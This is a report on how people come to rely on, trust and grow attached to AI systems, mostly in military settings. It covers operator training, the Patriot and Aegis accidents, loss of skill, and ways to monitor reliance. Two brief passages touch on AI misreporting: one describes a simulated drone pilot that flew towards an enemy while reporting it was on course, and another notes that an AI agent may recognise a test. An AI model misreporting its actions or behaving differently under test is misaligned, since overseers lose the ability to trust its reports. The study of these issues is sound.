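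In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson reject the term "collaboration" for work with AI. They argue that collaborators have similar status, or at least behave as if they do, and that each can form intentions and bear moral responsibility in comparable ways. Current AI systems do not meet this standard. A machine may have considerable freedom in how it pursues a goal, but a person always chose the goal, and that person's interests may differ from the user's. In most workplaces, the employer will own the supposed co-worker. Evans and colleagues therefore regard AI at work mainly as an extension of capital rather than labour, and think that respect for human dignity may require a sharp line between real and false peers.

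A hospital might introduce a scheduling program to its nurses as a new colleague, even though managers have set it to reduce staffing costs. A nurse who thinks of it that way may assume that it shares her concern for patients. If she knows whose goals it serves, she can better judge when to overrule it. Bryson (2026), in *Limits of Autonomy*, goes further and contends that others are already exploiting people's tendency to anthropomorphise.

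The argument is weaker in an army, where soldiers share many goals with their commanders and expect others to set those goals. But a soldier owes loyalty to the people beside her, and the word "teammate" may suggest that she also owes some to the drone. The word could also weaken her sense of responsibility. Johnson (2024), in *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, warns that people tend to feel less responsible for results when they work through humanlike interfaces and may use the AI as a scapegoat. He adds that humanlike behaviour could instead increase the responsibility others assign to the people who designed the system or worked with it.

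Operators can address Wood's practical concern without thinking of machines as teammates. A chemist handles an unstable compound with great care because it may react unexpectedly, and she need not regard it as a colleague to do so. An operator can likewise learn from an AI system's record to expect surprises. "Handler" describes her role better than "teammate" because it implies that the machine may act on its own but not that it is her equal. The phrase "human-machine team" does little harm if it means only that each depends on the other's output.

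### Detachment from the people a machine harms

An operator who learns not to care what happens to a machine might also stop caring about the people it harms. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, argue that autonomous weapons encourage cold, systematic killing, which degrades both the victims and those who carry it out. They accept that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage and fear, and that a machine feels neither. But some of the worst violence in history was orderly and unemotional. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes that weaken people's resistance to killing:

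- **Authorization.** People give up their own judgment to a higher authority. With an autonomous weapon, the authority may be the machine itself, because its calculations seem superior and few operators understand them.
- **Routinization.** The work becomes a series of small technical steps, which leave few occasions for moral doubt. An operator with seconds to respond has fewer still.
- **Dehumanization.** Victims lose their standing as people. An AI system identifies a target by matching data to a pattern, which may have little to do with who the person is or what they intend.

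Their examples include the American use of body counts to measure success in Vietnam, which rewarded soldiers for killing and treated many civilians as enemies. They also quote an intelligence source who said that in the American drone programme, a targeted person became "just a 'selector' to an analyst."

These cases show that people can kill in a detached way without autonomous weapons, but not how much such weapons would add to this detachment. Renic and Schwarz do not measure the weapons' effect on operators. Part of the danger they describe comes from too little detachment from the machine, because the operator defers to output that she should be able to question. An operator detached enough to overrule the machine would better protect the people it targets.

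Fondness for machines may also coexist with indifference to people. In *The Intimacies of Soldier-Robot Relations and the Making of Remote Warfare*, Hoijtink and Tröstl contrast soldiers' tenderness towards robots with the moral distance from which Western armies wage remote war on local populations. They suggest that treating robots as buddies gives soldiers a sense of control and helps make war bearable, and therefore possible. They also think the contrast could be useful, because people who notice that soldiers mourn a robot may ask why nobody mourns the civilians.

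The essay relies on anecdotes about robots, mostly from bomb disposal and mine clearance, work that often protects civilians. It gives no evidence that soldiers who were fond of a robot cared less about civilians. Johnson also raises the possibility that soldiers might come to see an AI teammate as more deserving of care than a human enemy. A study would have to measure fondness for machines and concern for people in the same soldiers to show whether one affects the other.

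Some operators may be unable to detach themselves from what a machine does, even if they can accept its loss. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025) disputes the idea that autonomous weapons will spare soldiers from moral injury, the lasting distress that can follow from taking part in or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. He argues that an operator may become morally "enmeshed" with her machine and feel responsible for a killing she did not choose.

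One of his arguments borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a truck driver who has done nothing wrong hits a child. Others should not blame the driver, but we would think something was wrong with him if he felt no more regret than a bystander. Similarly, an operator who launches a weapon that kills a family by mistake may feel that she killed them, even if the weapon selected the target.

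Alexander supports this with research on drone crews, who also kill from a distance. One study found no significant difference in rates of mental-health diagnosis between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, and a review reported more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. But drone crews take part in every step of a strike and see their targets in detail on a screen. The operator of an autonomous weapon might see much less, so she might be less affected or react only later. Diagnoses are also an imperfect measure of moral injury, which is distinct from post-traumatic stress disorder.

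The operator should therefore be detached from the machine's survival and free to reject its judgment, but she should still care about the consequences of using it. Losing a robot should trouble her mainly because of the work it can no longer do. If the robot injures a bystander, she should care about the injury, even if she is not to blame. An army that trained soldiers to feel nothing about either event would lose a restraint on their use of force.

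### Keeping the software and losing the body

Wood suggests pairing each handler with a particular AI program and loading it into a combat vehicle before a mission. If the enemy destroys the vehicle, the program survives, and the handler keeps a partner she knows. She could then treat the vehicle as expendable without having to treat the AI the same way.

This should make it easier to sacrifice the vehicle if a recent copy of the program exists elsewhere. If radio jamming prevents a backup during the mission, the handler will lose whatever the AI has learned since the last copy. A copy also does not preserve quirks in the hardware, so the bomb-disposal operator who named his robot Elly would still have had to learn the feel of a new arm and gripper.

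The handler may also transfer her attachment from the body to the software. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Kate Darling, one of the researchers behind the mallet experiment, says people become attached to social robots because of their physicality, seemingly autonomous movement and social behaviour. Moving a program between vehicles weakens the tie to a particular physical object. But a familiar style of movement may carry over, since Carpenter's operators could tell who was driving a robot from the way it moved. If the AI talks, its social behaviour carries over completely. The protests over GPT-4o show that people can become strongly attached to software that never had a body.

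Wood's proposal may well reduce attachment if the software only recognises vehicles or steers around obstacles, but with a conversational agent, the attachment would probably move to the software. That is still an improvement when operators are deciding whether to risk a drone, but it creates a problem when the software itself has to be withdrawn because it has a dangerous flaw or a safer version is available. Wood wants handlers to have a say in retraining and reprogramming, so their reluctance could delay the change. In the earlier example, sparing one robot wasted 0.2 units. If a safer version would save 0.2 units a month on each of 100 drones, a one-month delay would waste 20 units.

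### Rotation and appearance

Rotating operators between machines would give them less time to build a history with any one machine. Rotation works best when the machines are nearly identical, as with airport X-ray scanners. With older robots that each have their own faults, operators would lose some of the familiarity that helps them notice trouble, though a written record of each robot's faults could replace part of that familiarity. Rotation would do little to reduce attachment to a conversational agent that speaks and remembers in the same way on every machine.

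Designers could also avoid making military robots look human. Mamak and Kowalczewska give two reasons. The first, which they call the "patient threat", is that people may hesitate to sacrifice a humanlike robot, or may risk their lives to save it, because they are attached to it. The second, the "epistemological threat", is that soldiers may mistake people for robots, especially from a distance and in a hurry. Someone who deliberately shot a civilian could also claim to have mistaken the victim for a machine.

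A plainly mechanical shape would remove most of the second danger. Mamak and Kowalczewska acknowledge that it would only limit the first, because soldiers also become attached to robots that do not look human. No humanlike military robots were in the field when they wrote, so every story of soldiers' devotion concerned a machine that already met their standard. Their proposal might keep attachment from growing stronger as designs change, but it would not have prevented the cases that prompted the concern.

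It is also compatible with much of what Cappuccio and colleagues want. A tracked robot with no face can turn its camera towards where it is about to go, so nearby soldiers know what to expect. Designers could copy the human signals that help people coordinate and leave out those that invite sympathy.

### Limits on emotional language

Developers can limit how far a conversational model encourages attachment. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, written by OpenAI staff, foresaw people forming real emotional connections with ChatGPT and promised to use research on the subject in the company's Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave. It also commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good, which addresses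 one commercial motive for encouraging attachment.

In October 2025, OpenAI made its approach to emotional reliance a standard expectation for future models. According to Search Engine Journal, the company uses the term for signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. When a user seems to treat the model as a main source of emotional support, the model should encourage contact with other people and professional help. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards than earlier versions did.

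That figure comes from the company's own evaluations and from clinicians' reviews. It describes the model's replies and does not show whether users became less attached. The reduction is also relative, so if 10% of replies to such users had fallen short before, between 2% and 3.5% still would.

The rule protects people whose attachment damages their lives, but it does not cover someone like the analyst described earlier, who might resist a replacement because she has learned the old model's quirks. For work like hers, an employer could ask for a plainer style, in which the model reports results and uncertainty without expressing affection. This would remove some of the social behaviour that encourages attachment, but it would not change the habits she has built around the model.

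## Training operators to rely on AI appropriately

By the end of training, an operator should know where the machine fails, notice when it is failing, be able to work without it, and be willing to lose it. A course can teach some of these without the others. A bomb-disposal operator may have read that the robot's gripper slips in wet conditions and still not notice it slipping on a blurred screen. If she notices, she needs another way to finish the job, and she must be willing to leave the robot beside the bomb if that is the safest option.

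Most training experiments examine whether operators know about the machine's failures and notice them. Evidence on working without the machine comes mainly from aviation and medicine. The only evidence on operators' readiness to lose the machine comes from the interviews and simulated missions described earlier, which did not test any training method.

### Wood's proposal, from training to repair

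Wood wants future handlers to start working with a system while engineers are still training it. They should learn what data the engineers use, what mistakes the system makes and how the engineers correct them. They should also try to trick or break it, to find its limits themselves and see that good performance in one setting may not carry over to another. He compares buying a finished AI system to buying a trained dog, which may not obey an owner it does not know.

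The handler also decides when to use the system and stays with it through repair. Her experience may help technicians find a fault sooner, and she learns what went wrong and what they changed.

Trying to break the system is the best-supported part of the proposal, because experiments show that people check a machine more carefully after they have seen it fail. The case for watching its early training is weaker. A recognition program may make thousands of mistakes at first that the finished version never repeats, and a handler who remembers them could distrust it for the wrong reasons. She would learn more from the mistakes the finished version still makes. Wood presents the proposal as a sketch and has not tested it.

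Doctors whose hospital rents a language model cannot take part in its training, but they can collect past cases with known outcomes, including some that earlier versions got wrong, and test each new version on them before it affects patients. If a version fails on 10% of one kind of case, testing it on 29 such cases gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails on 2%, the same chance requires 149 cases. The hospital should therefore concentrate on the few kinds of case where an error would do most harm.

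Its contract can require notice of every change and access to the old version until testing is complete. Doctors can also use invented cases to look for faults in the new version and report them to the supplier. If the agent may recognise a test, they will also need records of its ordinary work.

### Practice with failures

Seeing a machine fail changes people's behaviour more than hearing that it might. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm for each fault it detected, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter made sure they knew it had missed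 them.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in practice. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others overlooked it. The warned students had probably learned from the first miss what the others had learned in practice.

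This experience did not make the students more careful about the aid's diagnoses. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. A course should therefore include failures of each of the aid's important functions.

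*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes a similar simulation with 88 students. The aid gave some of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and gave all of them one at the end. Only 4.5% of those who had seen the early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure also checked more of the relevant readings (97% compared with 92%) without taking significantly longer. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly.

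Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. Four of these five apparently had not taken in what they saw. Counting the screens a trainee opens would miss this error, so an instructor should ask what the readings mean before the trainee accepts a diagnosis. Both experiments tested people within hours of a failure, so they do not show how long the benefit lasts.

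Trainees also need to find out whether they were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that always argued for the correct answer with some people and for the wrong one with others. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. An operator may therefore learn little about a model's accuracy from months of practice on live cases if nobody tells her the outcomes.

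Too many staged failures could make trainees undertrust a good machine. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people saw an AI tool for making diagrams fail on 10%, 30% or 50% of its tasks. The more errors they saw, the less they would pay to use it. That reaction is sensible if the tool normally fails as often as it did in the sample, but a training course deliberately shows more failures than normal.

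If an instructor makes the machine in the earlier checking example fail in a fifth of the practice cases, a trainee who takes that as its normal failure rate will check everything. That is two and a half times as much work as checking only the hard cases. Instructors should tell trainees the real failure rate and which kinds of cases the machine fails on.

### Training a team to communicate

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of training in 30 teams that used a simulated drone to photograph targets on the ground. In each team, two participants served as navigator and photographer. They believed the pilot was a computer program, but a hidden researcher played the part.

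Ten teams had calibration training, in which they were told that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes, and that they should persist with it. Another ten had coordination training. In their practice mission, the pilot asked for and passed on information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60, to encourage its teammates to share information early. The remaining ten had only basic training.

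The teams then flew five missions, and problems occurred in all but the first. Some were equipment failures, such as a screen that lost its flight data. Others were failures by the pilot, which in one case flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course.

Teams given coordination training dealt with more of the pilot's failures than teams given basic training. Johnson and colleagues had expected calibration training to help with those failures and coordination training to help with equipment failures. Neither method made a measurable difference to equipment failures, and teams given calibration training performed no better than those given basic training. At the end, the calibration teams reported more trust in the pilot on a single question, but their scores on a longer questionnaire were not significantly different.

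The researchers took the lasting trust as a sign of better calibration. It could equally be overtrust, since the pilot had by then failed in four missions out of five. A warning that excuses failures in advance may simply make people more forgiving. Early communication may have helped because a navigator who expects a report at a certain moment notices when it is late or does not match the map. The study had only ten teams in each group, and a human played the machine, so the result needs repeating before an organisation bases a course on it.

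### AI literacy courses

General courses on AI have had mixed results. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports that users' mistakes spread into a chatbot's answers, which made both its advice and the users' final work worse. Training in AI literacy and prompting made the chatbot less likely to repeat users' wrong rankings, but users' errors still affected its advice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that similar training improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

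Another intervention caused undertrust. In 2025, Puppart and Aru found that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce high-school students' reliance on ChatGPT's wrong answers but made them ignore more of its right ones.

Longer courses do not fully protect professionals from flawed AI advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors assessed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose suggestions either had no errors or contained serious errors planted on purpose. About 70% consulted it, and the doctors given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. Since all the doctors had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

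The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in beginners or experts. The failure experiments are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since a few students still followed the wrong diagnosis after seeing an earlier wrong one. General courses probably achieve less because, like the general warnings discussed earlier, they do not help people tell good outputs from bad.

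### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire with or without a person's approval. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services used these similar systems. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account of Patriot by an Army psychologist who worked on such systems for more than 35 years.

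| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Automatic mode left crews few points at which to intervene | Crews could switch on separate automatic functions |
| Preferred use | Automatic mode was the default by 2002 | People made the decisions |
| Training | Short, with an emphasis on rote drills | Continual, with warnings that equipment can fail |
| Staffing | The Army reduced crews' experience after 1991 | Several qualified sailors helped identify each contact |
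| Fatal error | Crews trusted wrong classifications | A crew misread correct information |

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for crews to control each step, and the Army gained great confidence in the automatic mode, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned of the danger in a 1992 paper, but the Army later shortened training and used less experienced crews.

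Crews practised fixed procedures and qualified for duty by carrying them out correctly. Hawley argues that this made the operators brittle in the same way as the software, because neither could cope with ambiguous situations.

In the first 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, there were 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. If a system detected all nine attacks but mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, 41 of its 50 alarms would be false. A crew trained mainly on real missiles would not expect so many false alarms.

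Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and later a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. Commanders then kept the automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. The interceptor found no ballistic missile at the end of its path and homed in on the F-18.

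The officer either did not know what his order would do or forgot under pressure. Training can address both problems, but the standby procedure was introduced only after the first shootdown, so crews cannot have practiced it much. Requiring human approval would not have been enough either. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved the wrong target.

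The Navy's distrust of automation did not prevent the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

A 1991 Navy training manual shows why scepticism is not enough. It warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction, and told crews to send other aircraft to look at a contact that gave no reply, but to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short. A crew trained this way could distrust its equipment and still fire on weak evidence, so training must cover what to do when in doubt.

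A few accidents in different wars cannot prove which service trained better, and training was not the only cause. *Machine Failing* (2024) blames the gap between military users and software developers. Patriot once lost precision because its computer had run for too long without a restart. Specialists had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems that operators can do little about once a system is in service. Operators can work around a known fault only if someone tells them about it.

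After 2003, the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. In 2017, Hawley wrote that courses were still not much longer and that soldiers still changed jobs before they became proficient. In tests that departed from the script, crews continued to make errors like those of 2003.

### Loss of skill

An operator can overrule a machine safely only if she can still do the task herself. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, some before the centres introduced AI and some after. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The doctors may have come to depend on the AI to point out growths. But the study compared different patients at different times and had no control group of centres without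 AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

The concern that automation weakens operators' skills is much older than current AI. Bainbridge (1983) argued that when an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already, so she needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload. But automation tends to leave her with less practice. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice disrupted the speed readings, the autopilot shut off and the crew stalled the plane. Investigators and analysts worried that automation had weakened pilots' skills, though a flood of alerts also made the situation hard to understand.

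Regular practice without the machine could help doctors keep their skills, but it can put patients at risk if the machine helps. Doctors could instead practise on recorded examinations with known findings, which would also show whether their skills were declining. Hawley warns that it is hard to use simulators to prepare people for extreme situations, where skilled intervention matters most. Nobody yet knows how much unaided practice would be enough.

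### Pilots and uncrewed aircraft

*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes the US Air Force's Skyborg programme, which envisaged cheap autonomous drones flying ahead of crewed fighters. The drones would carry sensors and take greater risks, and the Air Force could accept losing some to protect other aircraft. In June 2025 the Air Force announced that an experimental unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada would develop ways for pilots and such drones to fight together, so pilots' training is developing alongside the tactics.

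Research has not settled what operators should practise. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a small experiment on the "pull-down effect", in which one drone's failure lowers trust in the others. The researchers left it to future studies to find out whether training reduces the effect.

When one drone fails, a pilot may be right to distrust the others too, because drones that run the same software can share a flaw. But ice on one drone's sensor gives her little reason to doubt a drone flying in clear air. Training should therefore teach her to look for the cause of a failure before she decides how much to distrust the other drones.

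### A model syllabus

The evidence supports some parts of the following syllabus much better than others, and no one has tested it as a whole.

| Part | What the operator does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Known limits | Learns the real failure rate and which cases cause failures | Plausible, but general warnings and lessons often fail |
| Breaking the system | Tries to make a safe copy fail | Untested as a training method |
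| Failure practice | Meets failures of every main function and learns the right answer each time | Good short-term results in small simulations |
| Overruling drills | Accepts or rejects a mixture of right and wrong outputs and explains why | Feedback helps, but the full drill is untested |
| Team communication | Shares information early and notices missing reports | One experiment with 30 teams |
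| Work without the machine | Performs the task unaided at regular intervals | Sensible, but the necessary amount is unknown |
| Sacrifice drills | Sends the machine to likely destruction and continues without it | Untested |
| Retraining after updates | Repeats the parts that a new version affects | Accidents show the need, but the method is untested |

Drills in overruling the AI should include plenty of correct outputs, because otherwise a trainee could pass by rejecting everything. Instructors can score trainees with the two reliance ratios described earlier. Trainees should do some drills under time pressure while handling other tasks, as the *Vincennes* crew had to.

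Wood wants training to teach operators that machines can be replaced. In a sacrifice drill, a trainee could use a robot she had worked with for weeks and face a situation in which the right choice would probably destroy it. Instructors would time her decision, then give her another robot to finish the job. Since attachment is more likely to affect decisions when little is at stake, the drill should also let her spare the robot at times by taking a detour or doing extra work.

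In some runs of the drill, keeping the robot should be the right choice, for example because the team has no other and more bombs lie ahead. Otherwise trainees may learn to waste machines. An army could destroy worn-out robots in some runs and use simulators for the rest, though trainees who readily give up a simulated robot may still hesitate to give up a real one. Researchers could test the drill by comparing trained and untrained operators months after the training, using robots that both groups had worked with for a long time.

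Retraining after an update should depend on what has changed. Boeing added software to its 737 Max that could push the aircraft's nose down and did not explain it adequately to pilots. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and investigators found that pilots had not reacted as Boeing assumed they would. In a 2023 recall, Tesla updated the driver-assistance software in two million cars and gave drivers optional notes but no training.

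If tests on known cases find no important change after an update, a short briefing may be enough. If the machine now fails in different cases, operators should repeat the failure practice and overruling drills for those cases. A new mode or wider permissions should require a new certificate, as a change of handler does for a dog team. If every update required half a day of retraining, monthly updates would take up six days of each operator's year. An organisation may therefore do better to install fewer updates, apart from urgent safety corrections.

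## Monitoring reliance once a system is in use

An operator who relies on a machine appropriately at the end of her training may not do so six months later. She becomes less watchful as the machine keeps working without trouble, and a heavier workload leaves her less time for each check. An update may also change which cases the machine gets wrong.

People often take more risks when they feel safer. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) reports that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and followed other cars more closely than drivers without them, but adds that later research found a less simple link between safety measures and risk-taking. A machine can also become less trustworthy even if nobody alters it, because the situations it faces can come to differ from those in its training. The National Academies call this "concept drift".

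A supervisor who sees only outcomes can easily miss these changes. If a machine is right 97% of the time, an operator who accepts every output without checking it has a 22% chance of making no errors in 50 cases. Poor work can go unnoticed for much longer when real threats are rare. Hardly any passengers carry bombs, so an airport checkpoint that would miss every bomb can have the same record as one that would miss none. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

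### Acceptance and override rates

The easiest measure to collect is how often an operator accepts or overrides the machine, because most software can log it automatically. Evaluators can learn very little from it alone. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 970 are right, and the operator accepts 970. Her acceptance rate equals the machine's accuracy, but that isn't enough to show good calibration, since all the operators below have the same rate.

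| Operator | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Mistakes in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches half the errors | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Rejects 3% at random | About 1 | About 29 | About 58 |
| Catches no errors | 0 | 30 | 60 |

Splitting the overrides by whether the machine was right, as the reliance ratios do, separates these operators. But this requires knowing the right answers, which in live work are often missing for exactly the cases that matter. If a doctor dismisses a program's warning of a tumour and orders no biopsy, nobody may learn for years whether the warning was correct. An audit can supply the missing answers, but reviewers would have to establish the truth in about 1,670 cases to find 50 of this machine's errors.

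Even a correct classification of an operator's reliance can be unfair to her. The National Academies point out that she may be right to rely on a machine that does a task worse than she would, if this frees her for something more important. They also describe studies in which people's trust divided into two clusters after highly reliable automation failed. A team's average level of trust could therefore differ from that of every member.

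Acceptance rates are useful only if the operator makes decisions that software can count. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. In such a system, an operator who approves an action by not intervening leaves the same record as one who has stopped watching. The Pentagon said in response that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions.

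### Planted test cases

Planted cases help when the correct answers are otherwise unknown, because whoever plants them knows what they contain. Airports use a method called threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the software displays a message that the weapon was not real. To test reliance on an AI system, the organisation has to plant a wrong output, such as a "clear" result for a bag that contains a gun.

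Suppose the operator who accepts 97% of recommendations receives 50 planted errors among her ordinary work. For each result, the table gives the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate.

| Planted errors caught | Estimated catch rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 25 of 50 | 50% | 37% to 63% |
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7% |

Fifty tests are enough to distinguish an operator who catches every error from one who catches none, but too few to rank two good operators. Even if two operators were equally skilled, a gap as large as 45 errors caught against 40 would arise by chance about 16% of the time.

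Acceptance rate and the share of planted errors caught work best together. An operator could catch all 50 planted errors by rejecting everything, but her 97% acceptance rate in live work shows that she doesn't do this. If she catches 45 of them, or 90%, she probably also caught about 27 of the 30 real errors in the last 1,000 cases. That would mean about three of her 30 overrides were mistaken.

That inference holds only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Suppose half of the machine's real errors are obvious and half are subtle, and she catches 95% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. Her true catch rate is about 63%, but a test that uses only obvious errors will put it at 95%. The best errors to plant are therefore the machine's own past mistakes, including near misses that other operators reported.

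Planting errors also changes how carefully people look. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Frequent planted errors may keep an operator alert, but the results will overstate how well she works without them.

She must also not be able to tell when she is being tested. As with blind tests of dog teams, it helps if nobody beside her knows which cases are planted. Infrequent tests are harder to anticipate, but the results come in slowly. At one planted error per 100 live cases, a round of 50 planted errors takes 5,000 live cases, and the system may be updated before the round ends.

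### Time spent before accepting

Software can record how long an operator takes to accept an output after seeing it. If the evidence takes at least 15 seconds to read and she accepts the output after 4, she cannot have read it all. This measure doesn't require knowing which outputs were correct, and it can reveal a change in reliance within days.

Long pauses are harder to interpret, because the operator may be studying the evidence or answering the telephone. She may also open every reading without taking it in, as some students did in the simulated life-support experiments. If she knows that software is timing her, she can also wait before clicking.

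Comparing her times on different cases is more informative. If she spends longer on blurred images than on clear ones, she is probably adjusting her checks to the difficulty. If she spends six seconds on every image, her trust may have little resolution. But an expert may decide quickly and well, so a supervisor should check the suspicion by planting errors before acting on it.

### Attention cameras

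A camera in a car can track the driver's face and eyes and trigger a warning when the driver looks away from the road for too long. Christianson and colleagues describe crashes in which people using driver assistance were asleep or looking at a phone. They propose that armed forces monitor operators as well as AI, much as air forces continually evaluate aircrew, but they accept that video will not suit every military task.

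They also state that in all accidents with automated vehicles, the operators had not monitored the system effectively. But a crash usually happens only when nobody intervenes in time, and crash reports leave out drivers who looked up and took over. The reports therefore can't be used to estimate how common inattention is or how much cameras reduce it.

Cameras are good at detecting gross inattention, such as a driver closing their eyes, but much worse at detecting overtrust. A driver may look straight ahead while thinking about something else, and an analyst may stare at a recommendation without questioning it. Cameras are therefore best suited to tasks where looking away is itself dangerous.

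### Speech, gaze and heart rate

Some researchers try to infer trust from signals people give off as they work, which would avoid interrupting them with questionnaires. The National Academies ask for behavioural measures of trust that do not interfere with the work.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, took this approach with pilots in its Air Combat Evolution programme, which develops AI for dogfights. In flights it described in 2021, a pilot in the back seat of a jet trainer managed a wider simulated battle. A safety pilot in front moved the controls as an AI directed, so that the AI seemed to be flying the plane. Sensors recorded the back-seat pilot's bodily responses, and the researchers compared the time he spent on the battle with how often he looked up to check on the flying.

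Those glances are a sensible measure of reliance, because a pilot who trusts the AI has less reason to check on it. But a pilot may stop checking because the battle overwhelms him. To judge whether his trust is warranted, researchers would also need to know whether he looks up more often when the AI is flying badly.

Heart rate and sweating are even more ambiguous, because both rise with fear, effort and hard turns, whatever the pilot thinks of the AI. In a 2018 laboratory study, Kumar Akash and colleagues used brain activity and skin conductance to tell trust from distrust, and their general model was right about 71% of the time. If a sensor detected overtrust equally well, and operators overtrusted the machine in 5% of their decisions, about eight of every nine alarms would be false. Such sensors need more research on trust under operational conditions and on how trust interacts with mental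 workload, both of which CSET has called for.

Sentiment analysis applies the same idea to what a team says. Software rates whether comments about the machine in transcribed radio calls or typed messages are warm, neutral or hostile. A sudden change might reveal a loss of trust after a failure, or growing affection. But tone can be a poor guide to decisions. The bomb-disposal operator who called his robot "honey" was still willing to send it to a bomb. Teams also tend to speak less when they are busiest, which is when a supervisor most needs the information.

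The content of speech is probably more useful than its tone. A supervisor could count how often a navigator asks for an overdue report or questions a position that doesn't match the map. In the simulated drone missions, teams that had learned to share information early dealt with more of the pilot's failures, so these exchanges are at least somewhat related to good teamwork.

### Regular interviews

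These records don't show why an operator acted as she did, and attachment is particularly hard to detect from them. An interviewer can ask when she last overruled the machine, what she now checks less than she used to, and whether she would accept an identical replacement. If she would not, the interviewer can ask why, since she may have learned the machine's quirks or may be fond of it.

Carpenter's interviews suggest that operators will talk freely about their robots but may not notice or admit a bond that affects their choices. Operators will also be less candid if the interviewer writes their performance reviews.

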